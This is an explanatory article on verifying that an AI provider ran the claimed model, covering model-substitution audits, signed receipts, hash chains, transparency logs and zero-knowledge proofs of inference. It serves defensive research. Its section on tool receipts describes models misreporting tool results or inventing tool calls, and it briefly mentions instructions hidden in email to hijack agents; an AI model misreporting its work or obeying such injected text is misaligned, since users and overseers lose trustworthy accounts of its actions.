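# Zero-knowledge proofs, trusted-hardware attestation and signed receipts for AI outputs: what each guarantees

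## What would a user need to check about an AI output?

Most people who use a large language model send text over the internet to a provider, which runs the model and sends text back, usually charging per token (a word or a piece of one). The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that applies them. With a hosted model, both stay on the provider's machines, and the customer gets a model name, a bill and a reply.

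Inference means running a trained model, and research on verifiable inference aims to give outsiders evidence about how a model produced a particular reply. The main kinds of evidence are signed receipts, attestations from trusted hardware, and cryptographic proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two dangers that users cannot rule out today: a routing service may quietly swap in another model to save money, and an attacker may tamper with the text on its way to the user. The research organisation FAR.AI mentions a concern for auditors on its page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*: outside evaluations of a model may no longer hold if the provider later runs a modified version.

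Suppose a customer pays for model A, which is large and expensive, and asks whether a patient can safely take two particular medicines together. The provider secretly runs model B, which costs far less to operate. The customer receives a fluent paragraph of about the right length, which may even be correct, and has no way to see that it came from B.

### What "genuine" covers

An honest run of the model has the form

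y = F(W, x, r)

where W is the weights, x the input, r the randomness, y the reply, and F the procedure that produces the reply from the rest. The input is more than what the customer typed. Providers usually put a system prompt in front of it, a set of standing instructions that the customer never sees, and x may also include earlier turns of the conversation and results from search or other tools. Randomness comes in because the model does not output words directly. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one at random, adds it to the text and starts again. A single number, the seed, usually determines the whole run of draws. In the swap, the provider computes F(W_B, x, r) and puts A's name on the result.

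Someone who calls the reply genuine is making a number of separate claims at once:

- The record is unaltered. The request and reply on file match what the two sides actually sent.
- A known party stands behind the record and cannot disown it later.
- The provider used the stated weights, A's and not B's.
- The provider used the stated input, hidden system prompt included, and cut nothing off.
- The provider computed F correctly, without skipping layers or doing the arithmetic more crudely than agreed.
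- Sampling was honest. The provider followed the stated rule for the random draws and did not keep redrawing until a reply suited it.
- The reply is fresh and complete: the provider made it for this request and sent all of it.
- The record has no gaps. If the provider made a thousand calls, an auditor sees a thousand, including the forty that went badly.
- The answer is true, or at least safe to act on.

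The swap to model B makes the claim about weights false, but every other claim can still be true. Model A can also run exactly as advertised and still be wrong about the medicines.

Cheating providers can save money in ways other than a swap, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving replies from commercial services, lists the common ones. Quantization, or storing the weights in fewer bits, changes W and usually F. Skipping layers changes F. Dropping the early part of a long conversation or using a cheaper system prompt changes x. Some providers speed up inference by having a small model draft tokens for the large model to check, and a provider that skips the check returns the small model's text. Replaying a stored answer to a similar question makes the claim of freshness false.

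Providers may also alter outputs for reasons other than money. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts a case from June 2026. The system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's behaviour and testing) for Anthropic's Claude Fable disclosed that the company would silently weaken replies when a classifier flagged a user as doing frontier language-model development. The methods it listed were changing the prompt (which alters x), adding steering vectors that shift the model's internal values while it runs (F), and light fine-tuning (W). The bill would have shown the same model name in each case. After an outcry, Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback to another model, Opus 4.8. A deeplearning.ai newsletter issue, *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, also reports the silent degradation and the reversal.

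### Hashes, commitments and signatures

All three kinds of evidence rest on a few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns data of any length, even a model's entire weights file, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that start with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that start with 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A customer who stores the hash of the reply about the medicines can therefore detect a single changed comma a year later, provided that nobody else could edit the stored hash.

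A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data so that its owner cannot change it afterwards. Suppose Alice wants to prove after a football match that she predicted the score. If she published only the hash of "3–1" beforehand, a rival could hash every plausible score and see which one matched. So she adds a long random string to her prediction, publishes the hash of the two together, and reveals both after the game. This is called a hiding commitment because it also keeps the data secret. Providers have the same problem when they serve a model that others can download, since anyone can hash the public file and recognise it. In Song's design, the provider commits to number formats, hidden prompts and the sampling key as well as the weights.

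A provider can publish a commitment to model A and still run model B, so the customer also needs evidence that a particular reply came from the committed weights.

A digital signature lets a user check who signed a message and whether the message has changed since. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the message, and anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can check that the value belongs to that exact message. Suppose the provider signs "Model A replied: yes, but only with food." The check fails if someone later deletes "but only with food". But it still passes if model B wrote the reply, because the provider did sign that sentence.

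The customer can check that evidence is fresh by putting a new nonce, a random number used only once, in each request. Evidence that includes that nonce cannot have come from an earlier answer.

### Who may be dishonest, and what a verifier holds

In the basic threat model, described in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a user or auditor checks a provider who advertises one model but may serve another, either to cut costs or because the advertised one is overloaded. The provider can also try to evade detection, for instance by recognising test questions.

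Real supply chains are often longer. A customer may buy from a reseller or a router, which passes the request to a host that the customer has never heard of. In November 2026 outside researchers reported that certain hosts had suffered data compromises or showed signs of breaking their own data policies. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the routing company responded by dropping three hosts and removing 125 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a given model) from its list of those eligible for zero data retention, some of them only as a precaution. The incident concerned data handling, but a model swap could happen at the same hidden point in the chain. Tampering can also happen after the model has finished. CCSD, at the University of Buenos Aires, lists modification of the finished reply among the things a client cannot check,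 along with the weights and the decoding. A customer who wants a refund might also doctor the record, so an honest provider has some use for evidence too.

What a verifier can check depends on which parts of the formula it has. Customers of a closed model have the visible request and reply but, as Song points out, never the weights, the full context or the seed, so they cannot check a reply by running the model again. Customers who rent an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama can download W and produce reference replies, though they may not know the host's system prompt, seed or number format. An auditor or regulator might obtain weights and logs by contract or by law, but must then establish that the provider actually serves those weights. A verifier can also be a program, which can check a signature instantly but may be unable to run a large model.

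### How often providers serve something else

The first broad measurement covered open-weight models, where a reference exists. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sampled replies from 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and compared them with replies from the weights that Meta had released. Their test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character, and then computes

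D = (average match among reference replies) + (average match among endpoint replies) − 2 × (average match between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same distribution, D should be close to zero. To judge whether an observed D is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the groups many times, recompute D each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed value.

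Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost a dollar or less. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Quantization, a watermark or a bug in the sampling code could each cause a failure, and the test does not identify which. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that changes outputs. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that Together had no part in the work.

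In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models to people who cannot access or afford the official service. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They then bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers, sent each a fixed set of questions, and compared the answers with a database of known models' answers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed this fingerprint check and three more looked suspicious. One reseller charged the full official price for GPT-5, but the answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Such a match is strong evidence of which model ran, but not proof, and results from unauthorised resellers are weak evidence of how official providers behave.

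The same audit includes a pair of models that closely matches model A and model B. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers tested them directly, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.6% and 42.9% on a set of PhD-level science questions, a gap few customers would notice. On competition mathematics, they scored 14.4% and 3.3%.

Passing the fingerprint check did not guarantee the quality of the official service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.8% on the official service to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. If so, they used the right weights but still cheated the customer. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) presents a test for this problem.

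A customer can often catch a swap from text alone, given many queries and a good reference. When Zhang and colleagues built endpoints whose true contents they knew, fingerprinting missed 5% of wholesale swaps and wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints. The equality test missed almost 19% of the swaps.

Subtler cheating is harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the replies of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, with 10,000 training samples per version, and accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing. Benchmark scores also barely differed, with the larger Llama 3 model scoring 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. Asking the model for its name doesn't work if the provider adds a system prompt with a false one. The equality test also did worse in their experiments than in the original paper. On smaller models it detected an 8-bit copy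 less than a fifth of the time. The reason is unclear, although the shuffling method they used can reduce the test's statistical power.

Substitution is even harder to detect when the provider mixes replies from both models. When only 20% of replies came from the 8-bit copy, the equality test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) treats mixed routing as a separate problem from full substitution and tries to estimate what share of requests goes to the wrong model. Because that estimate describes the endpoint as a whole, the customer cannot use it to determine whether A or B wrote the one paragraph about the two medicines.

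Log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each token it produces, come closer to that. They are sensitive enough to expose even quantization, and Cai and colleagues rate them the strongest signal available without special hardware. But the comparison needs a reference copy of the weights, so it can't be done for closed models, and four of the eleven providers they surveyed in March 2025 returned no log-probabilities. Honest providers' outputs also differ slightly. Even with randomness turned off, none of 100 test prompts produced exactly the same text on a commercial service as on the researchers' own machines. An auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest provider can try to stay within it.

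## What does a signed receipt prove?

A signed receipt is a short, digitally signed record of one AI call. Developers have proposed at least a dozen formats, mostly for agents (models that can act through software tools). The formats differ more in who signs than in their cryptography.

The example below follows the receipt format in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026). The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. Farley designed the format for software that decides whether an agent may use a tool, but implementers can add other types of receipt, so the provider of models A and B could use it for the reply about the two medicines.

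### Building and checking a receipt

The provider begins by filling in fields, here in JSON, a common text format made of names and values:

```
{
  "type": "example:reply",
  "model": "A",
  "input_hash": "sha256:...",
  "output_hash": "sha256:...",
  "nonce": "...",
  "issued_at": "2026-12-05T10:15:00Z",
  "issuer_id": "provider-key-1"
}
```

The hashes keep the receipt small and the patient's question out of it. For a short question that others could guess, a careful issuer uses a hiding commitment instead of a plain hash. Farley's optional mode gives each hidden field its own random string of at least 16 bytes.

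Next, the provider has to decide exactly which bytes to sign. Two programs can write the same JSON differently, for example by putting "model" or "type" first, or by writing 4.50 or 4.5. A signature made over one version would fail on the other. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, gives rules that leave only one way to write the data. A program removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names, writes every number in one style (2e-3 becomes 0.002) and encodes the result as UTF-8. The rules don't change the characters inside quotation marks, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as an "e" plus an accent still produce different bytes.

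The provider then signs those bytes. Farley's default is Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, and *HDP* (2026), a format for recording which human authorised an agent, combines it with the same JSON rules. The provider holds a secret number a and publishes A = aB, where B is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and aB means B added to itself a times. Computers can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from A to a without a large quantum computer. To sign a message M, the provider derives a one-time secret number r from its key and M, and computes

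R = rB
h = hash(R, A, M)
S = r + h × a (modulo a fixed large prime)

The signature is the pair (R, S), 64 bytes in all. The customer checks it by recomputing h and testing whether

SB = R + hA

A correctly generated signature passes because SB = rB + h × aB. If anyone changes a byte of M, h changes and the two sides of the equation no longer match.

The customer also has to hash their own copies of the question and reply, compare the results with the hashes in the receipt, and check the nonce. They must get the public key from somewhere other than the receipt, such as the provider's website over an authenticated connection. Otherwise a forger could write a false receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key. Farley calls a signature under an attacker's key "strictly worse than no signature at all", and added a rule against taking the key from the receipt after public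 testing of an early draft exposed the gap.

A signed receipt relies on unforgeability, which means that even an attacker who can get the provider to sign any messages the attacker chooses can't produce a valid signature on a new message. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the provider's private key signed these exact bytes. The signer may have stolen the key, and the time in the receipt is whatever the signer entered.

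Receipts may also have to last for years. For new deployments, Farley recommends ML-DSA-65, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that British officials have confirmed a new, undisclosed discovery affecting algorithms "currently in use". The officials see no immediate threat and haven't named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether Ed25519 is one of them.

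### A valid signature on a false statement

Now suppose the provider runs model B. It hashes the customer's question and B's reply, writes "model": "A", and signs the receipt. Every check passes. The hashes match because the customer did receive that reply. Only the model field is false, and nothing connects it to the computation, even if it holds a hash of A's weights instead of a name.

A signed receipt proves that the record is unaltered and that a known party signed it. The nonce shows that the provider made the receipt for this request, though the provider could have attached a new receipt to a stored answer. The user still has to trust the provider's claims about the weights, the computation and the sampling.

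A provider might support its claim by adding that an outside auditor has confirmed the model. Farley's format has a field for such evidence and sets strict conditions for relying on it. The auditor must have signed the statement separately, and the customer must get the auditor's key from elsewhere and have grounds to believe that the provider doesn't control it. Even then, the auditor has vouched only for its own statement. For example, an auditor might sign "model A passed our tests in June", and the provider could attach that genuine statement to a reply from model B.

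### Receipts signed by the software that runs the tools

A signature is stronger evidence when the signer saw the event and has no reason to lie about it. Agents involve more potential signers than a simple chat. When a user asks an agent about their email, the model requests a search, ordinary software called the runtime carries it out, and the model writes a reply from the results. The model may misreport those results or describe a search that never happened. The runtime can sign a record of each search with a key that the model can't access.

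*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system of this kind. For each tool call, the runtime stores the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, a few extracted facts such as senders' names, and the time. The model must label each claim in its reply (for example, as read from a tool, inferred, or taken from an outside source) and cite a receipt. A program then compares the claims with the receipts and flags the reply if, for example, the search returned three emails but the model reports five.

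Basu tested it on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages, 600 clean and 1,200 with a planted error of one of six types. The system caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios, and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. Asking the model twice and flagging differences caught only 45% of the errors. The system's detection rate was highest for invented tool calls (94.2%) and lowest for invented web sources (78.4%). The overall rate of 91% is inconsistent with the rates for the six error types, which average 87% even though each type had the same number of scenarios. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones. Between 8% and 15% of replies, depending on the model, lacked the required labels.

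Outsiders can't check these receipts. Basu uses HMAC, which computes an authentication code using a secret key. The same key makes and checks the code, so anyone who can verify a receipt could also forge one. The paper's formula for the code leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the code. The formula does include a hash of the raw output, so an auditor with that output could still check it against the hash and recount the results.

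The system protects users from a mistaken model, but not from a dishonest operator, who controls the runtime and its key. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) assumes that an attacker may have taken over the software directing the agent, for instance through instructions hidden in an email. Errico's specification therefore requires actions to be recorded at the point where they are sent to an outside system. This separates the signer from the model, but not necessarily from the company that operates it.

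Readers of such records also need to know which event the signer saw. In Farley's format, a receipt marked "allow" shows that a program permitted an action, but the action may have failed or never run. Recording the outcome requires another receipt.

### Receipts signed by the service that received the action

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) has the service that the agent contacts sign the receipt. Suppose an agent orders one of the medicines from an online pharmacy. The pharmacy records the type of action, hashes of the request and response, the result and the time. It encrypts this record with a public key from the agent's access token, so that only the agent's owner can read it, then signs it and publishes it in a public log. The owner later searches the log for entries tied to that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the records. The agent's operator has none of the pharmacy's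 keys, so it can't invent or alter a pharmacy receipt.

Figuera compared seven other formats and concluded that the receiving service doesn't sign in any of them. In most, the agent, its platform, or a proxy or gateway on the operator's side signs. The comparison seems too harsh on Signet, which by Figuera's description has let the server sign responses with its own key since version 0.4.

On a laptop, with a local stand-in for the public log, making a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. These times exclude the network delay of reaching a real log. Each receipt was 467 bytes. Figuera also lists ways around the scheme. A service can collude with the operator or sign an old event again as if it had happened twice, and an agent that uses only services outside the scheme leaves no receipts.

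Receiver signatures offer little protection against a model swap. The pharmacy receives an order but can't tell whether A or B composed it. When a customer only asks a question, the receiving service is the provider itself, so no independent party signs. Signatures could help more in a longer supply chain. If a host signs its reply and the model's name before a router passes them on, the router can't change the text or relabel B as A unless the host cooperates.

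### Hash chains and missing receipts

If a provider made a thousand calls and forty went badly, it can hand an auditor only the other 960 receipts, each with a valid signature. A hash chain makes such omissions harder to hide. In Farley's format, each new receipt can include the SHA-256 hash of the entire previous receipt, including its signature. If someone removes or edits receipt 500, the hash in receipt 501 no longer matches any receipt in the set. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, the chain check reports the first broken link, and an operator can erase old encrypted contents without breaking the chain.

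The provider has the signing key, though, so it can drop receipt 500, rebuild and re-sign the 500 that follow, and present a new, valid chain. An outsider would notice only if they had kept a hash from the old chain. Cutting receipts off the end requires no rebuilding, since every remaining link stays valid. Farley considers this the omission most worth guarding against, because the receipt an operator wants to hide is usually the latest. Numbering the entries, as *HDP* does, exposes gaps in the middle but doesn't reveal whether a chain that stops at 960 was once longer.

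The provider can rule out such changes by regularly signing a statement of the number of receipts and the latest hash, and storing it where the provider can't rewrite it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing the hashes of important agent records on a blockchain while keeping the records themselves private.

### Public logs

A transparency log is a public list designed so that nobody, including its operator, can change or remove an entry unnoticed. Browsers already use such logs to spot fraudulent website certificates. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, remains:

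leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)
node = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

Here ‖ means joining the data end to end. The first byte prevents anyone from passing off a node as an entry. To prove that the log contains a receipt, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root. For a log of a million receipts, that takes about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that entries have only been added to the log between an older root and a newer one.

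The log also gives each receipt a date that the signer can't choose. In Figuera's design, if someone steals a service's key, owners reject any receipt logged after the service revoked that key, whatever date the receipt contains. The log dates would also help if someone broke Ed25519, because forgeries would be logged after the break.

Valid receipts don't prove that a log has returned every relevant one. As Figuera points out, a log could return ten matching receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every check. To guard against this, an owner can download the whole log, or have services submit receipts to several logs. A log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general design for logs of signed statements, and Figuera sees a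 step towards signed statements of completeness in a draft from the same group.

A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of a log and show one to the regulator and the other to customers. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) describes this attack on the logs for website certificates. *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (transparency.dev, 2025) explains the usual defence, which is to recruit independent witnesses who check that each new root extends the last one and then countersign it.

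A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, considered how many countersignatures a client should demand. Suppose that m of n witnesses are honest. The operator shows one version to half of the honest witnesses and the other version to the rest, while the dishonest witnesses sign both. Each version then collects about

(n − m) + m/2 = n − m/2

signatures, and the client must demand more than that. But it can't demand more than m, or the dishonest witnesses could block the log by refusing to sign. With ten witnesses, eight of them honest, each version gets six signatures, so a threshold of seven works. With only six honest witnesses, each version can get seven signatures, and no threshold meets both conditions.

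The software that checks a receipt must also count logs correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking signatures and log entries. Before version 1.2.0, a single compromised log could satisfy a rule that required several.

transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* stresses that witnesses don't check whether the entries are true. If the provider logs a false "model A" receipt, good witnesses ensure only that everyone sees the same false receipt. A log also can't reveal a call for which the provider never made a receipt.

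### When the evidence is too thin for a conclusion

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, define when records are sufficient to settle a claim. Let τ be a complete run of a system, c(τ) the truth about the claim in that run, and φ(τ) the evidence that someone kept. The evidence is sufficient if, for any two possible runs,

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

If two runs leave the same evidence, the claim must be true of both or false of both. An ordinary receipt fails this test for the model swap, because models A and B could each have written the same paragraph about the medicines, and a provider that signs "model A" either way leaves the same receipt.

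Zhu and Chang applied the idea to experiments in which AI agents trade hotel rooms. Their program recomputes the results from 1,392 transaction records of earlier experiments and marks each claim as passed, invalid or inconclusive. It reproduced the outcome of every transaction. For the 792 records from experiments with language models, it started from the recorded offer, because a model may not write the same text twice. It also matched all five verdicts of an earlier manual audit. In one case, it rejected a comparison because sellers with and without a guardrail had used different offer formats. In another, the guardrail's estimated effect was +37.6, but the 95% interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, so the program returned "inconclusive". It gave the expected result on 11 planted faults and raised no false alarms on eight harmless changes.

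The researchers did the manual audit themselves in earlier work, and they accept that the five matches show only that the automation reproduces it faithfully, not that the results are independently accurate. They also compared how well different types of record could settle 12 claims about the experiments. Generic signed receipts settled none, receipts that also gave the auditor the buyers' private valuations settled six, and the full format settled all 12, as it was designed to do.

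To test for omissions, Zhu and Chang ran a new experiment with 30 transactions. Before any model ran, they signed the list of planned transactions and had it timestamped externally. They later withheld the last receipt. The other 29 still formed a valid chain, but when the program compared them with the list, it reported that coverage was inconclusive. Making the receipts increased the model's running time by 0.021% and added 9.9 kilobytes of data per transaction.

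One operator held all the keys in that experiment, and a transaction that never reached the list would have gone undetected. The rules may also be hard for outsiders to apply, since a language model asked to predict 11 of the verdicts from the specification got three right. An advance list works for a benchmark or a planned audit, but a provider can't list customer questions in advance, so an independent party would have to count live requests as they arrive.

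### Is a receipt more than the suspect's own statement?

Figuera objects that the party under suspicion writes most agent logs, and the same objection applies to a provider's receipts. A provider willing to put a false model name on an invoice can put it in a receipt too. The signature may even make matters worse if customers take "signature valid" to mean the contents are true.

A provider can sign a false statement, but the signature makes the statement harder to deny later. Without a receipt, a provider accused of swapping models could say that the customer had edited the reply or that a reseller had changed it on the way. A receipt ties the provider to a specific statement about a specific reply, which the provider can't alter later. If the reseller whose GPT-5 failed Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint check had signed receipts naming that model, a customer could have compared the result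 with the reseller's own statement about the same replies. Receipts also protect honest providers, because an altered reply has no valid signature.

Signed receipts can sometimes prove the signer's misconduct without other evidence. If a provider signs two different hashes for receipt number 500 in the same chain, anyone who obtains both can show that the provider kept two histories.

Signed receipts are also useful to regulators. According to Figuera, the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems and requires the organisations that deploy them to keep logs for six months. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) matches receipt fields to those provisions, to the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance and to a US framework for managing AI risk.

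How much a receipt deters cheating depends on how likely it is that evidence contradicting it will emerge. That evidence might come from fingerprinting, a former employee, a court order for server logs, a second run of the same model, or a receipt signed inside trusted hardware. If a provider serves a closed model and swaps only a few replies, such evidence may never appear, so the receipt may deter little. The signer also needs something to lose, because an anonymous reseller can abandon its key and start again under another name.

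Signing receipts added about half a millisecond and half a kilobyte per call in Figuera's tests, so overhead is hardly an obstacle. Yet Figuera puts adoption of the receiver-signed format in 2026 at zero, and attributes this to a lack of legal requirements and customer demand. That could change if regulators required receipts, if payment systems settled only calls that came with one, or if customers paid more for services that issue them. Providers that swap models would have an obvious reason to resist adopting receipts.

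## How can a cryptographic proof show that a neural network was run?

A proof of inference ties a reply to particular weights, which a signed receipt can't do. The provider publishes a commitment C to model A's weights, and with each reply it sends a proof of this statement:

the provider knows weights W that match C, and y = F(W, x, r)

A customer can check the proof using C, the prompt x, the reply y and the randomness r. They don't need the weights, and they don't have to trust the provider about anything in the statement. Checking the proof also takes much less computation than running the model.

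### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. In 1977, Freivalds found a quick way to check a matrix product. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) uses this method as a first example of a probabilistic proof.

The check works with remainders. In arithmetic modulo 97, every number stands for its remainder after division by 97, so 100 becomes 3. Suppose W holds the weights of a tiny layer, X holds the numbers going into it, and the provider claims that Y is their product:

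```
W = | 12   5 |     X = | 4   11 |     Y = | 78   50 |
    |  7   9 |         | 6    3 |         | 82    7 |
```

The top right entry, for example, is 12 × 11 + 5 × 3 = 147, which leaves 50. To check all of Y at once, the verifier picks a vector v of two random numbers between 0 and 96, say (10, 33), and tests whether Yv equals W(Xv):

Xv = (403, 159) = (15, 62)
W(Xv) = (12 × 15 + 5 × 62, 7 × 15 + 9 × 62) = (490, 663) = (5, 81)
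Yv = (78 × 10 + 50 × 33, 82 × 10 + 7 × 33) = (2430, 1051) = (5, 81)

The two results agree. If the provider had changed the 82 to 83, the second entry of Yv would have been 1061, which leaves a remainder of 91 instead of 81, so the verifier would have rejected the answer.

The altered entry adds 1 × 10 to the result because the first number in v is 10. The change would have gone unnoticed only if that number had been 0, which has a 1 in 97 chance. Changing more entries doesn't improve the cheat's chances. If a row contains errors e₁ and e₂, the cheat succeeds only when e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ = 0 modulo 97, which also has probability 1/97 for a random v. Checking with ten independent vectors would reduce the chance to about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁹, though real systems usually get small error probabilities by working with much larger sets of numbers.

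Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes 3n². For n = 5,120, the width of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary multiplication takes about 134 billion multiplications and the check takes about 79 million.

The provider must commit to Y before it learns v. If it had known v would be (10, 33), it could have replaced the second row of Y with (18, 94). Then 18 × 10 + 94 × 33 = 3282, which leaves a remainder of 81, so the false row would pass the check.

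Thaler's version of the check needs only one random number r, from which the verifier builds the vector (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹). Multiplying a row by this vector gives the value at r of the polynomial whose coefficients are the row's entries. Two different polynomials of degree at most n − 1 agree at no more than n − 1 points, so a wrong product passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p when the arithmetic is modulo a prime p. The rest of the proof also relies on the fact that two different polynomials of low degree rarely agree at a random point.

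### What a proof can guarantee

Completeness means the verifier accepts an honest proof of a true statement. Soundness means a cheating provider has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The matrix check is perfectly complete, but its soundness error of 1/97 is far too high for practical use.

Thaler reserves the word "proof" for systems that are sound even against a cheater with unlimited computing power, and uses "argument" for those that are sound only against cheaters with realistic computing power. Systems for neural networks rely on hash functions or similar tools that unlimited computing power could break, so they are arguments in this sense, though most people call them proofs.

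Knowledge soundness is a stronger property that requires the provider to have the weights. A proof that matching weights merely exist might establish nothing, because far more weight files are possible than 256-bit hashes, so many files match any given C, even if nobody could ever find a second one. The usual definition, given in *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), treats the prover as having the weights if they can be extracted from it. For any efficient prover, there must be an efficient program, the extractor, that can recover a valid set of weights from the prover's execution whenever the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.

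Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. The definition uses another imaginary program, the simulator, which must produce convincing transcripts without having the weights. If nobody can tell its transcripts from real ones, the real ones can't contain information about the weights. The simulator has an advantage that real provers lack, so its ability to produce these transcripts doesn't undermine soundness. In Chen and colleagues' system, it knows a secret number that was used to create the public parameters and should have been destroyed.

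A succinct proof is short and quick to check. A proof that is succinct, non-interactive and knowledge-sound is called a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). A SNARK that is also zero-knowledge is called a zk-SNARK.

A proof system can have some of these properties without the others. Freivalds' check is sound but hides nothing, because the verifier holds both matrices. A system whose verifier accepts every message, even an empty one, is complete, succinct and zero-knowledge, but it is not sound, so it proves nothing. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a working system for language models that is sound but not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a small random sample of the encoded weights, and anyone who collects about 19,000 proofs can reconstruct the model, which does no harm if anyone can already download it.

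Verifiable computation is the field of proving that a program ran correctly, with or without secrets. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes zkML as a way for a client to check a model's output while the server keeps the weights private. The architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers, is normally public. According to Cryptography Engineering's *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), the Ethereum community sometimes inaccurately calls verifiable computation "ZK". A provider with secret weights therefore has to check that a product sold as "ZK" does keep them hidden.

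### Turning a network into equations

The provider commits to its weights once, before it serves any customers. For each reply, it runs the model, records the intermediate numbers and proves that they satisfy a long list of equations.

The equations use a finite field, which in the simplest case means the numbers from 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo a prime p. Language models normally compute in floating point, a format for fractions that rounds results, and finite fields have no direct equivalent. Proof systems therefore multiply each number by a scale and round it to a whole number. With a scale of 256, 0.75 becomes 192. This whole-number version of the model, called an integer surrogate, can be somewhat less accurate than the original.

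After many multiplications, the whole numbers become too large and the model has to round them down to size. An equation can express this too. To prove that c is a divided by 2ᵏ and rounded to the nearest integer, the provider shows that

0 ≤ a + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2ᵏc < 2ᵏ

For a = 1,003 and a divisor of 16, the correct answer is c = 63, which makes the middle expression equal 3. It would be 19 with c = 62 and −13 with c = 64, so only c = 63 fits.

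Once the reply is finished, the provider can run the model once over the prompt and reply together. This gives the same scores at each position as writing the reply token by token. Solberg therefore proves that single pass and the choice of each token, rather than a separate pass for each token.

The proof covers only what the equations include. If they omit the rule for when a reply ends, every shortened version of a correct reply is also provable, and a provider could cut "but only with food" from the end of a reply. Solberg includes a stopping rule for this reason, and also derives the randomness from a nonce that the customer supplies.

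### Sumcheck

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to hold W, X and Y. The sumcheck protocol replaces these matrices with a few numbers.

The first step is to extend each matrix to a polynomial. W has two rows, row 0 and row 1. The expression (1 − s) × row 0 + s × row 1 gives row 0 when s = 0 and row 1 when s = 1, but it also has a value at s = 5, where there is no row. Doing the same for the columns gives a polynomial W(s, t), called the multilinear extension, that equals the entries of the matrix when s and t are 0 or 1. Larger matrices need one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers, so 8,192 rows need 13 variables.

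If Y is the correct product, then for every s and t

Y(s, t) = W(s, 0) × X(0, t) + W(s, 1) × X(1, t)

If any entry of Y is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and will rarely agree at a random point. Suppose the verifier picks s = 5 and t = 9. The matrix Y above gives Y(5, 9) = 59 modulo 97. The provider must show that the right-hand side is also 59.

The provider defines g(k) = W(5, k) × X(k, 9) and sends the verifier its coefficients:

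g(k) = 2 + 4k + 51k²

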